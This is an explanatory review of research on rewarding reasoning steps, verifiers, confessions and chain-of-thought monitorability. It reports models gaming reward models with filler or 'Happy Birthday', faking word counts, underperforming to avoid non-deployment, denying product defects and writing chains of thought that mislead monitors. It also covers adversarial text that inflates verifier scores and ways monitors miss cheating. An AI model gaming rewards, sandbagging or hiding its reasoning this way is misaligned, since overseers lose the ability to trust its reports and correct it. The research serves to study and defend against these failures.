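*Math-Shepherd* used a cruder label in its main experiments, counting a step as good if at least one of eight completions reached the right answer. The slip above would pass this test 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), or 59% of the time with four completions. This may explain why, in the team's check against 160 hand-labelled steps, the automatic labels were 86% accurate with four completions but became less accurate as the number of completions grew.

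Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against a PRM trained on these labels still raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones. A reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring the steps added about two points on each set.

After this training, however, the PRM's picks on the harder problems were right less often than the most common answer (41.1% against 42.3%), whereas before it they had been right more often (37.3% against 35.1%). The whole-solution reward model, which had played no part in this training run, also fell behind the most common answer. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the trained model had become too strong for its scorers, which fits both results. The model might instead have learned to write solutions that the PRM overrated, but that would not readily explain why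 the other reward model fell behind too.

### Fresh estimates and rewards for progress

Labels from a fixed completer can go out of date as the model improves. VinePPO, a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead estimates the value V_t during training. At points within each attempt, it samples new continuations from the current model and uses their success rate as the estimate. This replaces the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward.

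Scoring steps this way takes a lot of computation. With eight attempts at a question, ten steps in each attempt and eight continuations per step, the software needs 640 extra continuations for one question. Even with eight continuations at each point, the estimated advantage of the slip would typically be off by about 0.2 in either direction, which is large compared with its true value of −0.3.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, use a reward for progress that needs no extra continuations. If a* is the known right answer, the reward for token r_t is

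v_t = ln P(a* | q, r₁ … r_t) − ln P(a* | q, r₁ … r_t₋₁)

The reward is positive when the token makes the right answer more likely. The same formula, applied to whole steps in the example, gives the slip a reward of ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, and the correction a reward of +1.50.

### Useful steps and valid steps

The formula doesn't guarantee that a valid step scores above zero, or that a redundant or erroneous one scores zero or less. Liu and colleagues write that steps score this way, and they often do. Here are four possible first steps for the same equation, again with invented chances and a starting value of 0.4. The labels follow OpenAI's instructions.

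| First step | Valid | Human label | New chance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expands the brackets | Yes | Positive | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Copies out the equation again | Yes | Neutral | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sets each factor equal to 4 | No | Negative | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| Expands the brackets with a wrong sign | No | Negative | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The third step is the false rule from the lucky solution, and it scores more than five times as high as the correct expansion. A step's value measures how useful it is to the model that continues from it, and an invalid step can be very useful. Like an outcome reward, step values discourage the rule on equations where it leads to a wrong answer but reinforce it where it leads to the right one.

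Sampling more continuations won't fix this, because the step's true value is high. Step values also don't encourage a model to write steps that contribute to its answer. If the model has memorised the roots, its chance of success may be 0.98 before it writes anything, so every step would have an advantage close to zero.

The progress reward has a further problem. By Bayes' theorem, the formula is equivalent to

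v_t = ln [P(r_t | q, earlier tokens, a*) / P(r_t | q, earlier tokens)]

One method scores each token by comparing how likely it would be if the model were given the answer with how likely it is otherwise. The reward therefore favours text that a model would write when given the answer. That text may be a good derivation or a justification made up to fit the answer.

Liu and colleagues also found that the score changed little when they put a random answer in the prompt, or none at all. They used the version with no answer to choose tokens as a model wrote, which raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 from 40.8% to 56.7%. But since the score hardly depends on the answer, it can't mainly measure progress towards that answer, and it may partly measure how directly the text is written.

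A judge that reads a step can at least test whether it is valid. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites work in which labels from a language model judge made better training data for process reward models (PRMs) than labels from sampled completions. A PRM trained on such labels may also learn to miss the errors that the judge misses.

### How well process reward models find errors

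ProcessBench, a widely used test of this ability, contains solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. A PRM has to find that step or report that there is no error. The F1 score, here from 0 to 100, is high only if the PRM finds most errors and seldom flags correct work. The PRM that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained on OpenAI's human labels in *Stop Summation* scored 57.5, just above the previous best of 56.5 for a PRM. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the benchmark's creators found that PRMs often failed on problems harder than those in the usual training sets, and that ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step did better than PRMs.

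These scores are old, but newer tests have found similar weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) altered thousands of ProcessBench solutions and measured the change in two open PRMs' scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording that keeps the meaning | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
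| An unfounded assumption in one step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| A different question altogether | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, as it should. A solution to the wrong question should lose nearly all its score, but on average it lost a third or less. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork PRM reliably catches swapped questions while the Qwen PRM mostly misses them. However, their averages show a larger drop for Qwen, so it is unclear which is better at catching them.

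One attack on process reward models (PRMs) used a search to find text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens found this way, mostly formatting marks and words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems that hadn't been part of the search. The same attack raised a larger Skywork PRM's score only from 0.32 to 0.38 and failed against the Qwen PRM.

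Outside mathematics, the results are worse. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on answers to everyday questions from a Chinese search engine. A PRM had an F1 score of 32 out of 100 at finding false sentences, compared with 26 for a reward model trained on whole answers. Adding a written reasoning stage, in which the reward model first compares each sentence with the source documents, raised the PRM's score only to 34.

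### Why the way of adding up matters

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, so developers have to combine the scores into a reward. Suppose a five-step solution with a doubtful third step gets 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. If the reward is the average, a model could raise it by adding ten restatements of earlier lines, each scoring 0.99, or by writing one harmless sentence and stopping.

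| Response | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step solution | 3.95 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| The same solution with ten restatements | 13.85 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| One harmless sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Summing or averaging step scores rewards padding. Taking the product or the minimum doesn't, but both, like the average, give the highest score to a response that attempts nothing. Rewarding each step for how much it changes the value is safer, because a step that only restates an earlier one leaves the value unchanged and earns no reward.

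Lightman and colleagues encountered the padding problem before anyone trained a model on their labels. In an early phase of the project, labellers built solutions one acceptable step at a time. Many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress".

Models quickly learn to exploit these weaknesses in training. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of their own PRM's scores, the training collapsed after 25 updates. The PRM scored remarks about how to approach a problem more highly than attempts to solve it, so the model learned to write only the remarks. By update 80, its average on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

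Their remedy was to take the minimum. If r_i is the score of step i and step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get nothing. This kept training stable for more than 200 updates, and the model reached an average of 49.3%. But by update 270, it was exploiting the remaining loophole by writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model (PRM) processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless sentence can't reflect that no solution follows.

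*Reward Under Attack* reports the same collapse with a different PRM. Within 100 updates, a small Qwen model trained on the minimum score of the Qwen PRM earned the full reward with zero accuracy by answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so its reward was the score after the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the model never solved more than 4% of the problems. On new problems, its solutions scored 0.641 on average, up from 0.246 before training. When another model reworded them without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The same kind of rewording had hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions. A PRM can therefore pass a rewording test on ordinary solutions and still have stylistic weaknesses that a model will learn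 to exploit during training.

This was a harsh test because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, the competition problems were far too hard for it, and the reward included no answer check. The model had little room to improve honestly, so it is not surprising that it learned another way to raise its reward.

*ScalePRM* (2025) found that how the model exploits the reward depends on the reward formula. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the verdict on the whole solution 60%, solutions grew longer and longer. Dividing the step rewards by the number of steps led the model to put its whole solution into a single step.

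### Adding an answer check

An answer check gives no reward to an empty response, so most recent methods combine it with step scores. Cheng and colleagues applied their process reward model (PRM) to all of their roughly 8,000 training problems but applied the answer check to only a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests.

| Starting model | Answer check only, all problems | PRM only | PRM, plus answer check on a tenth |
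|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination scored highest for all three models. But for the first model, almost all of the gain over the answer check comes from one small test, the 2023 AMC competition, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Without that test, the first model's gain falls from 5 points to 0.6, while the other two models' gains remain above 3 points. Training with the PRM also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

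Combining step scores with an answer check can still fail. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores, training went well for about 360 updates and then collapsed within five more. The model had begun to write long, repetitive responses that happened to contain the right answer, and neither the answer check nor the PRM penalised the repetition.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores in a way that keeps the answer check in charge. Each attempt gets

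A = A_outcome + λ × S̃

where λ is a fixed weight. For a right answer, S̃ is a process score S based on the step scores. For a wrong answer, it is S minus the average process score of all the wrong attempts at that question. A wrong attempt can therefore do better than other wrong attempts, but wrong attempts as a group gain nothing from reading well.

In one example, the task is to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive w, x, y and z. The model assumed that all four are equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Its argument was fluent and received a process score of 0.736. Subtracting the average score for wrong attempts, 0.643, reduced the bonus to 0.093.

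With eight attempts per question, this method brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 74.9% on a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 69.7% for an outcome reward with 16 attempts. Without the subtraction for wrong answers, the score was 67.8%, slightly lower than with no step scores.

The average of ∇log P over wrong attempts alone points towards more wrong answers, and the subtraction removes that push. This explains why the subtraction is so important better than Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' argument that it only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. Their argument would hold if the average covered all attempts.

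The results are less clear for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method did best on three of six tests, but an outcome reward did better on the other three, including 66% against 57% on the AMC problems. The comparison also counts only the number of attempts, not the compute used to run the PRM, which the team says can substantially increase the compute needed for training.

The benefit nearly disappeared in a different kind of task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools, and a judge scored each turn. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed this, but the final score was only 0.568, against 0.559 for the outcome reward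 alone.

### Better reasoning or another judge to satisfy

Nearly all of these gains are in final answers. Flawed reasoning matters most here when the answer is already right, and the answer check can't detect it then. The strongest reason to score steps is that training continues to favour sound attempts even when every attempt at a question succeeds, because a PRM that detects a false rule gives the sound ones a larger bonus.

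But it also leaves the PRM as the only judge of reasoning in attempts that reach the right answer. An attempt that uses the false rule but presents the result in steps the PRM accepts gets the same bonus as a sound attempt. As with any fallible judge, omitting the flaw can then earn a higher reward than showing it. An answer check protects against "Happy Birthday" but not against this omission, because the final answer is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM brings back the "gameability and opacity" that answer checks had removed.

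The best direct evidence that step scores reduce flawed reasoning is still the 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues, in which step scores more than halved the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step. The problems were easy, and human raters with no stake in the PRM checked the solutions. Rubric rewards for whole solutions had a much smaller effect on harder problems. Later experiments with combined rewards show that a PRM can speed up learning and sometimes improve accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure what share of the right answers have flawed solutions.

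The two kinds of step score also fail in different ways. Values estimated from continuations depend on the answer check, so they create no systematic pressure to make a step look better than it is, but they reinforce false steps that lead to accepted answers. A process reward model (PRM) trained on judgements of validity can penalise the false steps it recognises, but it rewards the model for writing false steps it misses. PRM scores probably reduce flawed reasoning on problems that the model can learn to solve properly. On problems beyond the model's ability, convincing false steps are easier to produce than valid ones, so training is more likely to teach it to satisfy the PRM with false steps. If the scored steps are in the chain of thought, that pressure affects the same text that monitors rely on.

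## Rewarding reasoning that can be checked

A developer can give a whole response one score and still make that score depend on the reasoning. A proof, for instance, has no final answer to match, and it deserves full marks only if every step is valid. The hard part is finding a checker that a model can't easily fool.

### A prover that reports its own errors

DeepSeek tried to build such a checker for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) observe that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. They therefore first trained a verifier, a model that looks for errors in proofs, and then trained a model to write proofs.

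The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors, and gives its own score. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians' score, as long as its output follows the required format.

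This reward has the same weakness as an answer check, because a verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while listing errors that aren't there. To address this, DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier on mathematicians' grades of the verifier's analyses to judge whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate. That gain may be somewhat inflated, because the same meta-verifier measured it and supplied part of the reward.

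The prover then trained against this verifier. It writes a proof, followed by an analysis of its own proof with a score s′, and earns

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and m is the mark for the analysis. DeepSeek added the second part because a prover asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to declare it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. The table shows what the prover earns if m is 1 whenever its score agrees with the verifier's.

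| Proof | The prover admits a fatal flaw | The prover claims the proof is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0.24 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses the flaw | 0.76 | 1 |
| Sound, and the verifier accepts it | 0.76 | 1 |

Admitting a flaw raises the prover's reward if the verifier also finds it, but lowers the reward by 0.24 if the verifier misses it. On average, admission earns more only if the verifier finds more than half of such flaws. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only if the verifier is right. A flawed proof that gets past the verifier still earns full marks, so the prover has the usual incentive to write flaws that the verifier misses.

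The defence is to keep raising d as the prover improves. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any errors the verifier reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no analysis found a genuine error. These labels then trained the next verifier, and in the last two rounds they replaced human labels entirely. If the checks were independent, a flaw that one check finds 10% of the time would escape 64 checks only about 0.1% of the time. But the checks come from copies of one model, so an error that the model can't recognise could escape all 64.

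Human experts graded the finished system's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real errors in its own proofs. The human grades are better evidence than DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, because the verifier that the prover was trained to satisfy judged that comparison.

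The competition results also took a lot of checking. Each problem started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision. The results show that a model can learn to write sound proofs without an answer key, but they don't show how much the reward for honest self-analysis contributed. The formula scores only the proof and the analysis after it, so it constrains the chain of thought no more than an outcome reward does.

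### What Lean checks and what it leaves unchecked

Lean can check a proof without a learned judge. The model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. For example, suppose the theorem is that (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 exactly when x = 1 or x = −2. To use the false rule from the lucky solution, the model would have to prove that if a product equals 4, one of its factors equals 4. This is false because 2 × 2 = 4, so Lean rejects the proof even though both roots are right.

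The reward is still one number for the whole output, but a single invalid step reduces it to zero. In the formula for two kinds of reasoning, this makes the success rate of flawed attempts zero, so training can't favour them over sound ones. When every attempt at a question earns the reward, every attempt also contains a valid proof, which an answer check can't guarantee. This holds only if the software also rejects extra axioms and Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs.

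Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches the original question. A model could instead prove that 1 and −2 both satisfy the equation, which takes only substitution. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show that there are no other solutions. The loophole in Anwar and colleagues' formalisation environment was an extreme case, since even a theorem stating only "True" would have earned the task reward.

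A person or a language model therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the question. If a language model does this, the reward again depends on a judge that can make mistakes, though comparing one statement with one question is usually much easier than checking a long proof. For a fixed set of problems, people can write the formal statements in advance, so the model being trained cannot substitute an easier theorem.

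Lean also doesn't check explanations in English. A response could include both a valid formal proof and a paragraph that justifies the roots with the false rule, and most users would read only the paragraph. Lean doesn't check the chain of thought either, although a false idea there does less harm if the model later finds a real proof. For most questions outside mathematics and software, nobody has a formal statement to check.

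### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Prover-verifier games deal with the fallible judge by training it against a model that tries to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted an earlier theoretical game into a training method with three roles:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A helpful prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
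- A sneaky prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The roles train in repeated rounds, so each new verifier learns from the tricks that worked on the last one. In contrast, the PRMs that gave full marks to "Happy Birthday" stayed fixed while the model learned to exploit their scores. The method still needs an answer key during training to establish which solutions are correct.

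Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although the reward came from a small model rather than from human judgments. Training the prover to write for a weak checker apparently made its solutions easier for hurried people to check.

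The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The verifier could learn from each round, but the human checkers had no comparable training. So the method trains one model to write more clearly and another to deceive more convincingly, and it helps users only if developers release the first. It also does not guarantee that the helpful prover will write clearly about problems it gets wrong without detecting the error.

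Rewarding checkable reasoning can reduce accuracy, because a correct solution earns less reward if the verifier can't check it. Suppose an advanced method is right 90% of the time, but the verifier accepts only 60% of its correct solutions. A simpler method is right 75% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. The advanced method then produces correct, accepted solutions 54% of the time and the simpler one 67.5%, so training would favour the simpler method, even though it is 15 percentage points less accurate. A stronger verifier would reduce this loss of accuracy, but might also accept solutions that people can't follow.

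### A report rewarded only for honesty

Being right and being open about flaws conflict when one reward covers both. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate them. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession on request after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on the task can earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

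In one test, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, which could fool a judge that counted badly. In the confession, it reported that it had not met the word counts.

OpenAI then trained a model on this kind of task, using equally weak judges for the main answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge of the main answer, so its measured accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly every failure.

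Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing odds. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, cheating earns more reward. But once the model has cheated, it can prove that it did by showing how. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, a true admission earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because checking one specific admission takes less work than searching an answer for every possible fault. DeepSeek's prover doesn't have this advantage, because the verifier scores its proof separately and an admission can't help the verifier find the flaw.

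Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that believes a product of 4 needs a factor of 4 doesn't know it is wrong, so its confession would miss the flaw in the lucky solution. A confession is more likely to catch the tidied solution, where the response claims an expansion that the model never carried out, or a proof whose author noticed a gap and concealed it.

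Barak and colleagues also report an apparent step backwards in a newer training run. In one test, the model was told in its prompt that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed, which gave it a reason to underperform. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. That motive is the part that chain-of-thought monitors look for.

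The team compared confessions with chains of thought using OpenAI's monitorability tests. Many of these tests measure whether a monitor can tell that a hint or bias influenced an answer, and on those the monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Confessions improved the results on some of the other tests. Confessions also cover only a fixed set of questions, so they may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Their main advantage is that they still work when the model writes no chain of thought, so they may remain useful as models shift towards unwritten reasoning.

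A confession reveals bad behaviour without preventing it. Developers can use it to find faulty training tasks, but if they reduced the reward for the main answer whenever the model confessed, the model would lose reward by being honest. A model might also learn to behave as if such a penalty existed, even if training never applied one. OpenAI used relatively little computation and data, so the results don't show whether honesty would remain the easier option in a long commercial training run.

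### Training a chain to be informative

Unlike work on confessions, *Monitorability Is Trainable* trains the chain of thought itself. It uses Anwar and colleagues' mutual information reward, with no reward for solving the task. Training involves no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

Two changes make the reward harder to satisfy in unhelpful ways. The software caps the reward so that the most informative quarter of the chains for a prompt gain nothing from becoming more informative still. Training therefore concentrates on the chains that reveal least. The other change addresses private codes, which the information reward alone would tolerate. Let π₀ be the starting model and π the trained one. For a given prompt q and chain c, the method limits

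χ² = Σ π(a | q, c)² / π₀(a | q, c) − 1

where the sum runs over the possible outputs a. If a chain used to lead to either of two outputs half the time and now leads to one of them 90% of the time, χ² is 0.81/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 − 1, or 0.64. The experiments allowed between 0.4 and 1. Giving an old chain a new meaning uses up this allowance, while choosing a different chain does not. A code that the starting model already understood would escape the limit, however.

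The researchers tried this on three models whose chains they had made less informative. One was GPT-OSS 120B, which they had trained to write shorter chains. A judge model scored the chains' monitorability based on coverage and legibility. On science questions, the score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, which were not used in the training, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The original loss was small in both cases, so this is a fairly easy test.

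The other two are closer to concealment. A Qwen coding model had learned to pass the visible tests with faulty programs while writing a chain of thought that misled a monitor. A customer-support version of GPT-OSS 120B had learned to deny product defects, and was then given synthetic documents about a monitor that would have it shut down if it reasoned openly about concealment. Its chains of thought became less revealing, even though no reward had been applied to them. The last column is the rate of bad behaviour multiplied by the share of that behaviour the monitor missed.

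| Model and training | Cheated or denied a defect | Share of these the monitor caught | Bad and missed, as a share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, information reward only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 5% |
| Coding, with the χ² limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Support, information reward only | 0% | – | 0% |
| Support, with the χ² limit | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

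The version without the limit damaged the model in coding, although it looks better here. Only 20.7% of the model's programs were correct, against 48.6% with the limit, and roughly two thirds failed even the visible tests. The monitor also flagged 20% of the programs that involved no cheating, compared with 4% with the limit.

Most of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. When the researchers gave the new chains to the old coding model, it wrote correct programs from them, so it already had the ability, and training had made chains that led to correct programs more common. This is welcome, but it differs from getting a model to be open about a flaw it still has. The higher detection rates suggest that openness also increased somewhat, though the coding monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

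Models that had not been deliberately damaged also improved. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting from the chain whether a response would be safe. There is weaker evidence that the written steps came to matter more to the answer. Among the models trained to write short chains, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 37% to 42%, well within the margin of error. In other models, chains became longer and such passages became sparser. Rewarding CIR, as Yu and colleagues did, is a more direct attempt to make the written steps matter to the answer.

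### Whether readable reasoning has to cost reward

These gains are compatible with Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that monitorable chains must reduce performance at the frontier. Their theorem concerns the highest reward a model could reach, so it doesn't apply to these models, which were all far below that maximum. Such a model can become easier to read and better at its task at the same time.

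Xiong and colleagues saw monitorability improve under an outcome reward alone. They link the early gains to the model's outputs becoming less varied, as it settled into fewer and more predictable patterns of reasoning. The gains were smaller with longer chains of thought and very hard tasks, where monitorability would be most likely to conflict with performance.

In the coding experiment, a lower reward didn't mean the model had become worse at writing correct programs. The original task reward measured only whether programs passed the visible tests, and the share that did fell from about 97% to about 75% after the new training. Yet the share of correct programs more than quadrupled. If the reward had been accurate, a drop would have meant worse performance, which Anwar and colleagues did find on science questions in an earlier experiment. The newer method preserved or improved accuracy on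 two other tests after training for short chains, so performance doesn't always fall, but nobody has measured the effect on a leading commercial model.

Another objection is that developers shouldn't train the chain directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, advises against training chains to "look nice" and, where appropriate, against training them for anything except better outputs and actions. An information reward conflicts with the wording of that advice but is closer to its purpose, which is to keep a model's reasoning from diverging from its actions, because the reward falls when the chain stops predicting the output. Still, the researchers haven't shown that the gains would survive further training or new pressure to evade a monitor. Until someone does, a developer who uses the reward would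 risk damaging one of the few ways to see a model's reasoning.

### Learning to cheat in removable parameters

These methods all change what earns a reward. GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) changes where the network stores what it learns and leaves the reward as it is. Hu and colleagues developed it as an alternative to penalising detected cheating. In work they cite, such penalties led some models to impersonate the judge and others to cheat more subtly.

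GRAFT adds a small set of new parameters, called an adapter, to the network. A monitor flags outputs that seem to exploit the reward. Flagged outputs keep their full reward, but the resulting updates can change only the adapter, which developers delete after training. Open and hidden hacks get the same reward, as they do when only the answer is checked, so neither method's reward encourages hiding.

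If training only discarded the flagged outputs, the model would still learn from every hack the monitor missed. Deleting GRAFT's adapter can reportedly remove those hacks too. *Gradient Routing*, the work it builds on, suggests why. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, researchers confined the updates for 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a set of parameters. After they removed those parameters and briefly retrained the model on virology, its perplexity was about 20% higher on virology text but only 3% higher on other text. The model also got worse at predicting virology words outside the list of 20. Once part of a network has begun to learn a subject, it seems to learn related material too.

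If hacks behave the same way, the adapter will absorb missed hacks that resemble those the monitor catches. An entirely different kind of hack might still affect the main parameters. False alarms also do harm, because they put legitimate learning into the adapter, which developers delete.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested GRAFT on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in environments where a penalty had taught models to cheat undetected. Deleting the adapter reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models kept their improved performance on the intended tasks. The monitors were simple, and the paper studied reward hacks rather than invalid derivations that reach the right answer. A proof verifier or a PRM could in principle flag such derivations, but the errors it missed would matter more if flawed steps have less in common with each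 other than hacks do.

The largest test trained Qwen3-32B on a leading model's transcripts that included reward hacking, and Qwen did not learn to reward hack. Because it was trained to imitate recorded behaviour, it had no opportunity to discover new hacks during the run.

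## How concealed flaws can be detected

When a chain of thought shows no flaw, the model may have reasoned soundly or may have left a flaw out. The text can be identical in both cases, as with the sound and recalled solutions to the equation. The number of flaws a detector flags doesn't show how accurate it is, because the flaws it misses look like sound work. Researchers therefore need tasks where they know by some other means whether the reasoning was flawed.

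### Three ways to know the truth

OpenAI built such tasks for *Monitoring Monitorability*. The suite's 13 evaluations span 24 environments and fall into three types, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

In an intervention test, the model answers the same question with and without a change to the prompt. One such test uses anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model judges the person who posted the anecdote, and in some prompts the user claims to be that person. If the claim shifts the model's verdicts, a monitor should find signs of that influence in the reasoning. OpenAI found very low monitorability on these anecdotes, so models can apparently side with a user without saying so in their reasoning.

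A process test uses problems with only a few known solution paths. In one, the task is to find the speed of a particle called a muon that exists for 2 × 10⁻⁶ seconds and travels 1,000 metres. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives a speed faster than light, so a model that gets the right answer, about 86% of the speed of light, almost certainly used relativity. Experts listed three ways to solve the problem, and the monitor checks whether the chain of thought contains any of them.

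An outcome-property test uses the finished work to check a monitor. If a model's program passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to predict this from the model's reasoning.

None of the three directly tests for a false step that leads to the right answer. Process tests come closest, but they check whether a known method appears in the chain, not whether every step is valid.

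### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss flaws or raise false alarms. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of flawed responses that it flags, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the others that it leaves alone. OpenAI multiplies the two:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The g-mean² score multiplies a detector's true positive rate by its true negative rate, so a detector that flags everything scores 0 and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. F1 would be a poor choice here because it depends on how common the flaw is. With both rates at 0.99, F1 is 0.99 if half the responses are flawed but only about 0.17 if one in a thousand is, while g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Training changes how often a model cheats, so F1 could fall between two checkpoints even if the cheating was as easy to spot as before.

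For the same reason, g-mean² doesn't show how many of a detector's flags will be right. A detector with both rates at 0.9 has a g-mean² of 0.81. If 2% of 10,000 responses hide a flaw, it flags 180 of the 200 flawed responses but also 980 of the 9,800 others, so only about 16% of its flags are right. The table compares this detector with two others that have almost the same g-mean².

| TPR | TNR | Hidden flaws found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
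|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 180 of 200 | 980 | 16% |
| 0.82 | 0.99 | 164 of 200 | 98 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 198 of 200 | 1,764 | 10% |

Anyone who has to read every flagged response would much prefer the second detector. OpenAI notes that safety researchers often set a fixed false alarm rate on ordinary traffic and then report the share of bad behaviour caught. OpenAI did not calibrate its monitors this way, though it says false alarms haven't been a big bottleneck when it monitors its own coding agents for deception.

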